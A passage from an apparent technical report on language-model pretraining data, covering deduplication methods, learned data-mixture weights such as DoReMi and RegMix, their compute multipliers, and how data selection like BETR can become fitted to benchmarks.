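For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. For the two travel pages, the chance that a given band matches, J^8, is 0.20, so MinHash catches the pair about 96% of the time. For two pages with a similarity of 0.3, J^8 is 0.000066 and the chance that MinHash matches them is 0.09%. The computer sorts pages by their band values and considers only pages that share one, which avoids the 5 × 10^17 comparisons.

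More hash functions give a sharper cut-off. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, in 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these match probabilities for the two settings:

| Similarity J | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

Penedo and colleagues accepted the less sharp cut-off because it takes about an eightieth of the hashes. Swapping the number of buckets with the number of hashes per bucket greatly changes which pages match. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives its setting as 20 buckets of 450 hashes, but with that setting MinHash would catch two pages with a similarity of 0.99 only about 20% of the time. The numbers are almost certainly reversed, and Penedo and colleagues describe the RefinedWeb pipeline as using 450 buckets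 of 20 hashes.

A MinHash match is only a candidate duplicate. Lee and colleagues also required that the two token sequences be at least 80% alike, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. Five years later, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence of exact hashing, then MinHash, then an edit-distance check. Its pipeline skips the full check for some very repetitive groups to save time, and its developers accept some mistaken removals.

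Using MinHash, Lee and colleagues identified 3.0% of C4's documents and 13.6% of RealNews's as near-duplicates. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for about two passes over the original and deduplicated versions of C4. Models trained on the deduplicated versions had no worse perplexity on ordinary text, even though they saw fewer tokens. Matching the original quality with 7% fewer tokens is a compute multiplier of about 1.08, small compared with those for quality filters.

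The measured effect of deduplication depends on the test text. Models trained on deduplicated data did clearly worse on validation pages that had near-copies in the original training data, presumably because the model trained on the original data had trained on those near-copies. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a higher test loss for deduplicated C4 in 146-million-parameter models trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens. This may have the same explanation, since the test text came from ordinary C4, with its duplicates.

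### Pages that say the same thing in different words

MinHash can't match two pages that give the same information in different words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) looks for such pages with embeddings. It embeds every document, groups the embeddings with k-means (an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points), and compares documents only within a cluster. Where documents lie closer together than a set distance, it removes the extra ones. Removing half of a subset of LAION, a collection of captioned images, halved the training time with little loss in performance. For language models trained on C4, Abbas and colleagues report only an improvement over earlier methods.

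*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) added a step that favours variety. It first runs SemDeDup, keeping 75% of the documents, then clusters those again and discards the ones nearest each cluster's centre, which are the most typical. The second clustering matters because templated pages, such as machine-generated advertisements for Nike shoes, form dense clumps that use up k-means clusters in the first clustering. Results were much worse without the second clustering.

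In their largest experiment, Tirumala and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, using about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. They kept a quarter of the documents from a pool that MinHash had already deduplicated, so the gain comes on top of ordinary deduplication. The model reached the baseline's final perplexity with about 20% fewer training steps, and its average accuracy on 16 tests was about 2% higher. This saved 4,300 GPU hours of training, while embedding the pool took 888. The compute multiplier is therefore 1.25 before counting the compute used for selection and about 1.19 after. The saving grew with model size up to 6.7 billion parameters, and they project a net saving of 22% at 175 billion, but they didn't train a model that large.

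D4 worsened perplexity on validation text from web crawls, so a developer who judged it by web loss alone would have rejected it. It improved perplexity on other text and on a set of instructions with answers. The web validation pages lay close to the typical pages that D4 discards. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, perplexity on web crawls had a slight inverse relationship with test accuracy.

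There is little later work on D4. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied it after SemDeDup to text about manufacturing and found no further gain, though it tested only a specialised model on a single benchmark, early in training. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents in which up to 99.96% were still redundant after deduplication by matching word sequences. According to the paper, a fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.95, discards useful technical pages near the boundary, so it uses a weighted vote instead.

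### Why removing more can hurt

The FineWeb team got a better model by deduplicating each web crawl separately than by deduplicating all the crawls together, although they had expected more deduplication to be better. After basic cleaning they had about 36 trillion tokens. They first ran MinHash over all the crawls together, from newest to oldest, and dropped any page that matched one they had already kept. That left 4 trillion tokens. A test model trained on 350 billion of them scored little better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page could survive once per crawl. That left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on this text matched the RefinedWeb model.

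To find out why, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on text from one 2013 crawl. One used the 31 billion tokens that global deduplication kept. The other used the text that global deduplication removed, which came to 171 billion tokens after deduplication within that crawl. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The pages that were kept had more advertisements, lists of keywords and broken formatting.

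Good pages tend to stay online and get copied, so they recur in later crawls. Text found only in an old crawl is often junk that nobody kept. When a developer keeps only one copy of each page across all crawls, the junk makes up a larger share of the training text. Deduplicating within each crawl leaves 50 copies of a page that lasted through 50 crawls, which roughly weights pages by quality. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies. They also tried lighter ways of deduplicating across all crawls, such as keeping one page per web address, which removed 71.5% of the tokens. All of them did worse than deduplicating within each crawl.

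They acknowledge that their test understates the effect the remaining duplicates would have in a larger run, because a sample of 350 billion tokens from 20 trillion contains few copies of any page. In a simulated worst case, where 100 crawls were identical, most documents in a sample of 1 trillion tokens appeared several times, some up to 16 times. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would use about 1.8 trillion tokens.

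More recent pipelines have gone back to global deduplication but record how many copies each page had. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates and measures what share of pages at each cluster size fails its quality rules. In French, pages with no copies and pages with the most copies both failed more often than average, while those in between did better. In a step called rehydration, FineWeb2 repeats pages from the cluster size with the lowest failure rate so that they appear ten times in the training text, and gives the other cluster sizes weights based on their failure rates. In tests on nine languages with models of 1.46 billion parameters, the gain from deduplication varied widely, and languages that gained little from it still gained from rehydration.

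*K2-V2* (2025) gives the same reason for deduplicating across 99 crawls, which is that developers can then decide which text to repeat. Global deduplication followed by this kind of repetition doesn't contradict the FineWeb result, because pages no longer all have equal weight. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the question of how many copies to keep also arises for passages within pages.

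### What the remaining copies cost

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, directly measured how much compute repeated text wastes. In their runs, 90% of the training tokens came from fresh documents and 10% from a smaller pool that the model saw R times. They varied only R and kept total compute fixed. If the repeated text were merely useless, it would waste about 10% of the compute. At the worst value of R, a 344-million-parameter model only matched the loss of a run without repeats that used 67% of the compute, so replacing the repeats with fresh text would give a compute multiplier of about 1.5.

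The damage was greatest at moderate repetition, around 155 copies for that model. With fewer copies, the repeats behave more like ordinary text, and with far more, the pool is so small that the model can memorise it without much harm to the rest. The most damaging number of copies fell as models grew, almost in inverse proportion to their size, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would put the number below one for very large models.

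These figures are worst cases, since real duplicates don't all have the most harmful number of copies. Repeats raised the loss by only 1 to 4%, and the conversion into compute relies on a curve fitted to six runs. The largest run used about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Deliberately repeating well-chosen text, by contrast, can help.

Near-copies may also matter more to larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the parameter changes that a page and its translation would cause. In weak models the two changes had little in common, but in stronger ones they became more alike, so a translation increasingly acted as a second copy. If a model trains on n pages that express K distinct meanings, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how alike the changes from two pages with the same meaning are, the effective number of pages is:

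n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With a billion pages and 100 million meanings, n_eff is 500 million when ρ is 0.1 and 167 million when ρ is 0.5. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to test this on translations. Instead, they trained models of up to 344 million parameters on exact repeats, a pessimistic stand-in, and found that a limited pool of text hurt the larger models more. If this holds for real near-copies, small experiments understate how much semantic deduplication helps in a large run.

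### Memorised text and leaked tests

Deduplication also reduces how much training text a model repeats word for word. Lee and colleagues had their 1.5-billion-parameter models write 100,000 passages without a prompt. When the model had trained for one pass on the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens belonged to stretches of 50 or more copied exactly from the training data. Deduplication cut this to 0.19% with MinHash and 0.14% with exact matching. Copied text can include phone numbers and other personal details, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) argues that less leakage is reason enough to deduplicate the training data of a model meant for use, even if its scores don't improve. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on deduplicated data memorise less, but attributes some of the remaining memorisation to missed duplicates. Deduplication also doesn't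 remove a password that appears on only one page.

The same tools find overlap between training and test text. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of RealNews's had near-copies in the corresponding training sets. Such overlap can greatly inflate scores. Transformer-XL, an older language model, had a perplexity (lower is better) of 10.1 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on the rest. Removing the overlap makes the reported score worse but more accurate, without making the model more capable.

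A single MinHash run can save compute, make a model less likely to leak its training text, and remove overlap between training and test data. Only the saved compute adds to capability, which is a problem for any agreement that restricts research by naming methods. A ban on deduplication research would also stop work on privacy and accurate testing. Exempting deduplication as routine cleaning could let through D4, which discards typical pages even when they aren't duplicates, and the rehydration weights in FineWeb2, which determine how much of each kind of page a model trains on.

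## Learning how much of each source to train on

Mixture weights set how much of each source a model trains on, as FineWeb2's rehydration weights do for kinds of page. Much of the research on them uses the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, research papers, court opinions, source code and emails from the bankrupt company Enron. The Pile's makers set its weights by judgement. Testing just three settings for each source would take 3^22, or about 31 billion, training runs. Researchers instead train small proxy models, which need little compute, and use them to predict a good mixture for a large model.

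### How DoReMi finds its weights

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, look for weights that let a model learn every source well. To do that they need to know how much a model still has to learn from each source. Its loss on the source is a poor guide, because some text stays hard to predict however long a model trains on it, and other text is easy from the start. They use excess loss, which is the difference between a model's loss and that of a reference model that has finished training. The method has four steps:

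1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some initial weights, such as the Pile's default ones.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, from scratch. At every step, measure its excess loss on each source and raise the weights of the sources where the excess is large.
3. Average each source's weight over all the steps.
4. Discard both small models and train the large one on text drawn in the averaged proportions.

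In symbols, the proxy's training solves this problem:

min over θ, max over α, of Σ_i α_i [L_i(θ) − L_i(ref)]

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters, α_i is the weight of source i, L_i(θ) is the proxy's average loss per token on that source, and L_i(ref) is the reference model's. The weights add up to 1, so the maximum puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss, and the proxy learns to make its worst excess loss as small as possible. In practice the weights move gradually. Each step multiplies every weight by a factor that grows with the excess loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and mixes in a small equal share:

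α_i' = α_i exp(η λ_i) / Σ_j α_j exp(η λ_j)

α_i(new) = (1 − c) α_i' + c/k

λ_i is the excess loss on source i in the current batch, and tokens that the proxy already predicts better than the reference count as zero. Xie and colleagues set the step size η to 1 and the equal share c to 0.001, and k is the number of sources. The equal share keeps any source from vanishing completely.

The table works through one update with three sources and invented losses, supposing that the proxy lags behind the reference on every token.

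| Source | Old weight | Proxy loss | Reference loss | λ | exp(λ) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.333 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.822 | 0.426 |
| Chat logs | 0.333 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.258 |
| Code | 0.333 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.316 |

The three exponentials add up to 4.277, and 1.822/4.277 is 0.426. The equal share changes each result by less than 0.0001. Chat logs have the highest loss but end up with the lowest weight, because the reference model's loss on them is nearly as high as the proxy's. The updates compound, so if the losses never changed, web pages would have about 95% of the weight after ten steps. But the proxy also trains at each step, with each source's loss counted in proportion to its weight. It learns web pages faster as a result, so their excess loss shrinks and their weight stops climbing.

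Xie and colleagues tested whether DoReMi needed both parts of the excess loss, the proxy model's loss and the reference model's loss. With 280-million-parameter models, the average loss over the 22 sources was 2.32 with the Pile's default weights and 2.13 with DoReMi's. It was 2.62 when they favoured the sources on which the proxy had the highest loss, and 4.18 when they favoured those on which the reference had the lowest loss.

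### What DoReMi gained on the Pile

In the main experiment, the reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters and the large model had 8 billion. The large model trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, which takes 5 × 10^21 FLOP. DoReMi raised the weight of the Pile's Common Crawl pages from 11% to 61% and cut the weight of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five tests rose from the baseline's 20.0% to 26.6%. Three of the tests consist of trivia-style questions, one measures reading comprehension, and one requires predicting the last word of a passage. The model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, about 2.6 times faster.

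The model's loss also fell on all 22 sources, including those that had lost most of their weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text, and gains little from more examples of text that is close to random. They illustrate this with three artificial sources that use a vocabulary of three words. The first source always uses the same word, the second uses the words 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the third uses them equally often. A simple model starts by assuming that all the words are equally likely and then corrects its estimates by counting. After n samples from a source, its expected squared error is:

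error = (nH + Δ) / (n + 1)^2

H measures how unpredictable each source is (0, 0.46 and 0.67 for the three), and Δ measures how wrong the model's starting assumption was (0.67, 0.21 and 0). With three samples from each source, the errors are 0.042, 0.099 and 0.125. The starting assumption was exactly right for the third source, so its three samples only add noise. Every source improves with four samples from the first, five from the second and none from the third, which gives errors of 0.027, 0.070 and 0. An untrained model's starting assumption is never exactly right for a real source, so the example shows only that a gain without any trade-off is possible.

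The gain was smaller on the eight-source training data of GLaM, an earlier Google model. One round of DoReMi did about as well as the baseline, which weighted the sources equally. A second round, with a new reference model trained using the first round's source weights, did as well as weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on the test tasks.

### RegMix: many tiny models and a regression

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replaced the long proxy run with many short ones. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, every one on a different random mixture of 17 Pile sources. (They left out the others for copyright reasons.) They measured a score y for each model and fitted a regression that predicts the score from the weights x_1 to x_n:

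y = ω_0 + ω_1 x_1 + … + ω_n x_n

The coefficient ω_i measures how much the score changes as source i takes up more of the mixture. This linear version assumes that a source helps equally whatever else is in the mixture. A second version, built from many small decision trees, can capture interactions between sources. Predicting the scores of a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds on ordinary processors. Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted scores and trained the large model on the result.

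The method relies on what they call rank invariance, the assumption that if one mixture beats another in a tiny model, it also does so in a large one. They tested this by training 64 models of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, again on random mixtures. The tree-based regression, fitted only to the tiny models, ranked the 64 models by loss with a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the linear one. Training more proxies also improved the predictions more than training each proxy for longer. Beyond about 250 million tokens per proxy, extra training hardly helped, and 512 proxies trained on 200 million tokens each gave better predictions than 128 trained on 800 million.

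The same 64 models, each trained on a different mixture, had average accuracies on 13 tests ranging from 43.7% to 47.9%. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, they ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%. A model trained on RegMix's mixture averaged 49.0% on the same 13 tests, better than any of the 64. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens, or 4 × 10^21 FLOP, a RegMix mixture still beat the Pile's default weights on most tests.

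DoReMi uses only losses on the training sources, so no test question can influence its weights. RegMix can predict any score that a tiny model can produce, including accuracy on a benchmark, and the developer chooses which. Liu and colleagues chose the loss on the Pile's Common Crawl pages because, among their 64 models, it followed benchmark accuracy more closely than the loss on any other source, including Wikipedia. Benchmarks therefore influenced the choice of target, even though the regression never predicted a benchmark score. Difficult benchmarks are harder to target directly. Even their 1-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on MMLU, so 1-million-parameter models would give the regression almost nothing to fit.

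### Newer methods on the same data

*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao et al., 2026) extends RegMix to mixtures that change during training. RegMix uses only each proxy's final loss, whereas *REGMIX-D* records the loss at six points and fits a regression that predicts the next loss from the current step, mixture and loss. Each proxy therefore supplies five examples for the regression instead of one, so 128 proxies give 640 examples, compared with 512 examples from 512 proxies in RegMix.

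The large run starts on the Pile's default weights. At each of five switch points, it changes to the mixture with the lowest predicted next loss. In the offline version, the developer plans every switch in advance and feeds each predicted loss into the next prediction, so errors can build up. The online version uses the large model's actual loss. That loss is lower than a proxy's because the large model has a thousand times more parameters, so Zhao and colleagues first multiply it by 1000^0.05, or about 1.41, to put it on the proxies' scale. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens of the Pile and averaged their scores on 13 tests. With 128 proxies, the offline version scored 47.93% and the online version 48.15%. RegMix scored 47.41% with 512 proxies.

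Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, returned to DoReMi's approach of adjusting the weights within one proxy run. They found that DoReMi's weights swung sharply during a run and did not settle. They attribute this to the model seeing each text only once in pretraining and every update depending on the losses in one small batch. Their method, ByDoRe, keeps a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights. At each step it draws a mixture from the distribution, trains the proxy on a batch with those proportions, and shifts the distribution towards mixtures that lower the loss on held-out web pages. A penalty helps keep the distribution from narrowing to a few mixtures too early. With ByDoRe the weights changed smoothly, and the search needed one 1-million-parameter proxy and 400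 million tokens.

All three papers trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same 17 sources. The tests and their settings differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Mixture (average accuracy, %) | Liu and colleagues, 25 billion tokens | Zhao and colleagues, 25 billion tokens | Yuan and colleagues, 150 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's default weights | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.8 |
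| Common Crawl pages only | 46.8 | – | 47.8 |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| RegMix-D, online, 512 proxies | – | 48.4 | – |
| ByDoRe | – | – | 48.5 |

Every learned mixture in the table beats the default weights, by 1.7 to 3.6 points. But training on Common Crawl pages alone, which requires no search, achieves about four-fifths of RegMix's gain in both papers that tried it. RegMix's own mixture was 87% Common Crawl. These methods mostly improve on the Pile's default weights by using more ordinary web text, which helps on tests of this kind.

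Most of the remaining differences are about as small as the variation between repeated runs. Liu and colleagues also trained five models per mixture and evaluated them on another nine tests. RegMix averaged 41.5, Common Crawl alone 41.2 and DoReMi 41.1, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. They took DoReMi's weights from the original paper and rescaled them to the 17 sources, which may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage. ByDoRe's lead of 0.3 points over RegMix is no larger than this spread. RegMix-D's lead of 1.0 point is more convincing, especially since all 26 variants that Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't include a model trained on Common Crawl alone, and their main results give no spread between repeated runs.

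### Learned weights against equal weights

Beating the Pile's default weights is an easy test if those weights were poor. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead compared learned weights with an equal share for every source. It used six combinations of two, three or seven sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned public collection, and measured average perplexity over the sources. The best of the existing methods beat equal weights on five combinations, and the worst on one. DoReMi beat them on three. On two others, which combined web pages with code from GitHub, its perplexity was 5.3 and 6.9 points higher than the equal-weight baselines of 36.0 and 41.6.

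These results are compatible with DoReMi's gains on the Pile. Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with the default weights and measured question-answering accuracy, while the SlimPajama results use perplexity averaged equally over the sources, which naturally favors equal weights. On GLaM, Xie and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for one round of DoReMi over equal weights. The SlimPajama models were also very small, with 160 million parameters and at most about 660 million training tokens, or 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

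Chen and colleagues traced the failures to an assumption about how sources affect one another. The methods that adjust weights during a run all imply a formula of this form:

L_i(next) = L_i(now) − Σ_j A_ij p_j

L_i is the loss on source i, p_j is the share of source j in the mixture, and A_ij is how much training on source j lowers the loss on source i. The formula explains about 95% of the variation in loss when A is fitted to real runs. But each method sets A differently, and often wrongly. DoReMi in effect sets A_ij to zero whenever i and j differ, which assumes that training on one source never helps with another.

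Suppose training on web pages lowers the loss on web pages by 0.10 and the loss on code by 0.05, while training on code lowers the loss on code by 0.12 and does not change the loss on web pages. Training on web pages lowers the total loss by 0.15 and training on code lowers it by 0.12, so web pages should get more weight. A method that ignores effects between sources compares 0.10 with 0.12 and gives code more weight.

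Chen and colleagues' own method, Aioli, measures A during the training run. It uses part of each stage to train briefly on almost only one source at a time, and records how the loss on every source changes. It uses these changes to solve for A and then updates the weights. Aioli needed no extra training runs and reached lower perplexity than equal weights on all six combinations, though only by 0.5% to 1.2%.

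### Why weights from small runs can fail

The size of the proxy can change the answer. Xie and colleagues repeated their search with four proxy sizes and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of weights:

| Proxy size (parameters) | Average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the Pile's default weights) | 20.0 |
| 70 million | 21.1 |
| 150 million | 22.5 |
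| 280 million | 26.6 |
| 1 billion | 22.4 |

The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave worse weights than the 280-million-parameter one, even though a larger proxy should resemble the final model more closely. It gave Common Crawl pages a weight of 12%, compared with 61% from the smaller proxy, and favoured another web source instead. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy's training procedure works badly at larger sizes because it multiplies the loss on each source by that source's weight, whereas the final model trains on more text from sources with higher weights. Their main result uses the best of the four proxy sizes, which a developer could identify only by training the large model several times. RegMix seems less sensitive to proxy size, since proxies of 1 million and 60 million parameters led to similar mixtures. However, Liu and colleagues checked rank invariance only up to 1 billion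 parameters. Repeating the test at 3 billion would have taken as much compute as training one model of that size on 3.2 trillion tokens, which was more than their compute budget allowed.

The length of the proxy run matters too. Chen and colleagues gave each method only half a full run's worth of extra training steps to learn its weights, then used those weights for a full run on all seven SlimPajama sources. Equal weights gave a perplexity of 26.4 (lower is better), DoReMi's gave 28.8, and the worst method's gave 37.7. Trying ten mixtures on runs a twentieth of the full length and keeping the best gave 27.7, also worse than equal weights. When Aioli adjusted the learned weights during the full run, four of the five methods beat equal weights. Yuan and colleagues found a direct cause of such failures, since the order of importance of some Pile sources reversed when they trained on ten times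 as much data.

Small sources can also run out, which a short proxy run doesn't reveal. In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues used only two sources, GitHub code and the Enron emails. RegMix's mixture averaged 33.2%, compared with 37.7% for human-set weights. On SciQ, a science quiz with four answer options, the model trained on RegMix's mixture scored 25%, the same as chance. The Enron emails total 1.76 gibibytes, or roughly half a billion tokens at four bytes each. They could fill half of a 1-billion-token proxy run without repeating, but if they filled half of a 150-billion-token run, the model would train on each email about 160 times. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor result to a breakdown of rank invariance, and running out of emails is probably part of the reason.

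ByDoRe's winning mixture has the same weakness. It put 31% of the weight on Wikipedia, which makes up about 5 billion tokens of the Pile. A 150-billion-token run would therefore repeat every article at least nine times, and a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, with about 1.8 trillion tokens, would repeat each one about 110 times. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes unlimited text from every source, as most methods of this kind do. A developer near the cap would have to find much more text that resembles Wikipedia or use a lower weight than the one found with the proxy.

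### Which results amount to a compute multiplier

Of these results, only DoReMi's speed-up on the Pile is a compute multiplier. The 2.6-fold speed-up leaves out the search, which took 8% as much compute as the full 8-billion-parameter run, or the equivalent of 16,000 steps. With the search included, the developer uses 91,000 steps' worth of compute instead of 200,000, a multiplier of about 2.2. This figure is for one average over five tests, at a fixed model size and about one two-hundredth of the compute allowed by a cap of 10^24 FLOP. With proxy models of 150 million or 1 billion parameters, the speed-up was a little under 2. Xie and colleagues also report an average speed-up of 4 for main models of 280 million to 1 billion parameters when the proxies were the same size as the main model. But the search then adds two more full-sized runs, so the developer uses more compute than training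 without DoReMi would take.

The other experiments compare scores or perplexity at fixed compute, so they don't show how much more compute the old mixture would need to match the new one. ByDoRe's search took 127 times less compute than RegMix's, and RegMix-D needed only a quarter of the proxies, but these figures aren't multipliers on total compute because the search is a small part of it. RegMix's whole search took 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.3% of the compute for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens.

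Even the multiplier of 2.2 depends heavily on the old mixture, in which Common Crawl made up only 11% of the text. Liu and colleagues trained a model on Common Crawl alone, and it did as well as the one trained on DoReMi's weights. A developer who starts from FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline already trains mostly on web text, so learned weights would probably give a much smaller multiplier on tests like these. They might matter more for code and mathematics, which those datasets largely lack. RegMix's mixture gave no weight to GitHub or to the Pile's mathematics problems, but that would not have lowered its score on any of the tests used to compare mixtures on the Pile.

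## How data selection gets fitted to benchmarks

Quality filters, like mixture weights, can end up fitted to the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. A researcher writes a filter, trains a model on the text it keeps, checks the model's benchmark scores and revises the filter. After enough rounds, "high-quality" text comes to mean text that raises those scores.

### How test scores feed back into the filter

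According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the paper that introduced BETR, Li and colleagues chose the examples of good text for training DCLM's classifier by picking candidate sets by hand and testing each one against benchmarks. OpenHermes instructions combined with r/ExplainLikeImFive posts scored best. Penedo and colleagues also used benchmark scores to set FineWeb-Edu's minimum grade, and Wang and colleagues used them to choose the examples of good text for Ultra-FineWeb.

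Some of the improvement such a loop finds is luck. In the BETR paper, ten copies of one model were trained with different random starting values and data order, and their average scores over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. A team that tries 20 equally good filters and keeps the one with the best score will therefore report a result about 0.45 points too high, on average. Retraining with the chosen filter would remove that error. But luck can't explain the gap of 5.3 CORE points between DCLM's winning classifier and the one built on Wikipedia. That gap would survive retraining and could still be specific to the tests.

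AI agents can now also run the loop of selecting data, training and testing. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) fixes the model, the training recipe and the tests, and lets an agent change only the data. With small data budgets, the agents matched strong selection methods designed by people. They often did so by making small edits to an existing rule rather than trying a different kind, which is an efficient way to fit data to a fixed set of tests. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tries to guard against such fitting by having agents improve performance in several domains at once and scoring the results on separate benchmarks.

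### Choosing text by its likeness to test questions

BETR leaves out the trial and error and aims at the benchmarks directly. Most benchmarks come with practice questions, called a training set, that are separate from the test questions. BETR uses the training sets of ten common benchmarks, with equal numbers of questions from each, and works in four steps:

1. Turn each practice question into a short document with its answer, and embed these documents together with 10 million pages sampled from the pool (less than 0.1% of it).
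2. For each of the 14,000 or so questions, rank all 10 million pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank that it gets from any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to tell the best-scoring 10% of these pages from the rest.
4. Run the classifier over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

Scoring a page by its best rank on any question matters because a page about why ice floats may be ideal for one science question and useless for the others. When the researchers rewarded average similarity instead, the models' average score fell from 62.2 to 58.2. To reach the top 10%, a page had to be among the 200 or so closest of 10 million to at least one question. Even these pages weren't near-copies of the questions, since their cosine similarity (1 for embeddings that point in the same direction) was only about 0.5.

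A simpler method did worse than BETR. The researchers trained a fastText classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. It was right 99.5% of the time, but models trained on the pages it chose averaged 59.7. BETR's classifier was right about 75% of the time, and the researchers suspect that it learns more useful features because its task is harder. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that even a classifier trained directly on the target tasks can pick up irrelevant features, and that the pages it rates highest aren't always the ones most like the benchmarks.

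### BETR's compute multipliers

The BETR researchers tested 11 datasets, each with models of 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. That came to more than 500 models, and the researchers use them to draw curves from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. They first fitted the loss on each benchmark's correct answers to this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters (N), B/D^β is the loss from having too few training tokens (D), and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A second curve for each benchmark converts loss into accuracy. The researchers calculate accuracy from loss because loss changes smoothly with compute, while the accuracy of small models can change erratically. MMLU accuracy was so irregular in the usual format, where models answer with a letter, that they instead scored the probability the model assigned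 to the text of each answer.

The selections came from two pools. DCLM-RefinedWeb holds 24 trillion tokens of lightly cleaned web text, and Nemotron-CC holds 6.3 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic rewrites. The table gives each selection's compute multiplier over the unfiltered pool, averaged over the ten benchmarks.

| Selection | DCLM-RefinedWeb | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's high-quality subset | – | 1.7 |
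| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 4.7 | 4.7 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks had a multiplier of 1.8 over the DCLM-Baseline classifier. On Nemotron-CC, its multiplier was 2.5 over the same classifier and 2.8 over Nvidia's subset. DCLM-Baseline's multiplier of 2.6 over unfiltered text on DCLM-RefinedWeb was measured directly, and it matches the figure implied by BETR's 4.7 over unfiltered text and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline added less on Nemotron-CC, probably because rewriting had already improved that pool.

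DCLM-Baseline's multiplier of 2.6 is an average of very different gains. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, its multiplier was 10.2 on ARC-Easy, 8.7 on the harder ARC-Challenge and 5.7 on MMLU, but 1.2 on HellaSwag, 1.1 on WebQuestions and 1.0 on PIQA. Nobody gave the classifier any ARC questions, but its gains look like those of a filter aimed at school exams. Repeated selection by test scores would produce this pattern, but so would a filter with no particular aim if knowledge tests are easier to improve by filtering. Either way, a developer who switched from raw web text to DCLM-Baseline would gain the equivalent of ten times the compute in school science and nothing in everyday physical reasoning.

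### Aiming at one benchmark

To see how precisely data selection can steer a model, the researchers used BETR to target each of the ten benchmarks separately. For each one, they trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. The table shows some of the results, with the score on the targeted benchmark in bold.

| Target (accuracy, %) | MMLU | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | PIQA | Average of ten |
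|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 27.4 | 33.7 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 56.0 |
| MMLU | **53.0** | 25.3 | 59.2 | 74.1 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 42.2 | **48.8** | 67.0 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| LAMBADA | 26.2 | 25.5 | **75.5** | 74.4 | 52.1 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 17.3 | 65.0 | **82.6** | 53.5 |
| All ten | **48.9** | **40.4** | **74.0** | **81.3** | 62.3 |

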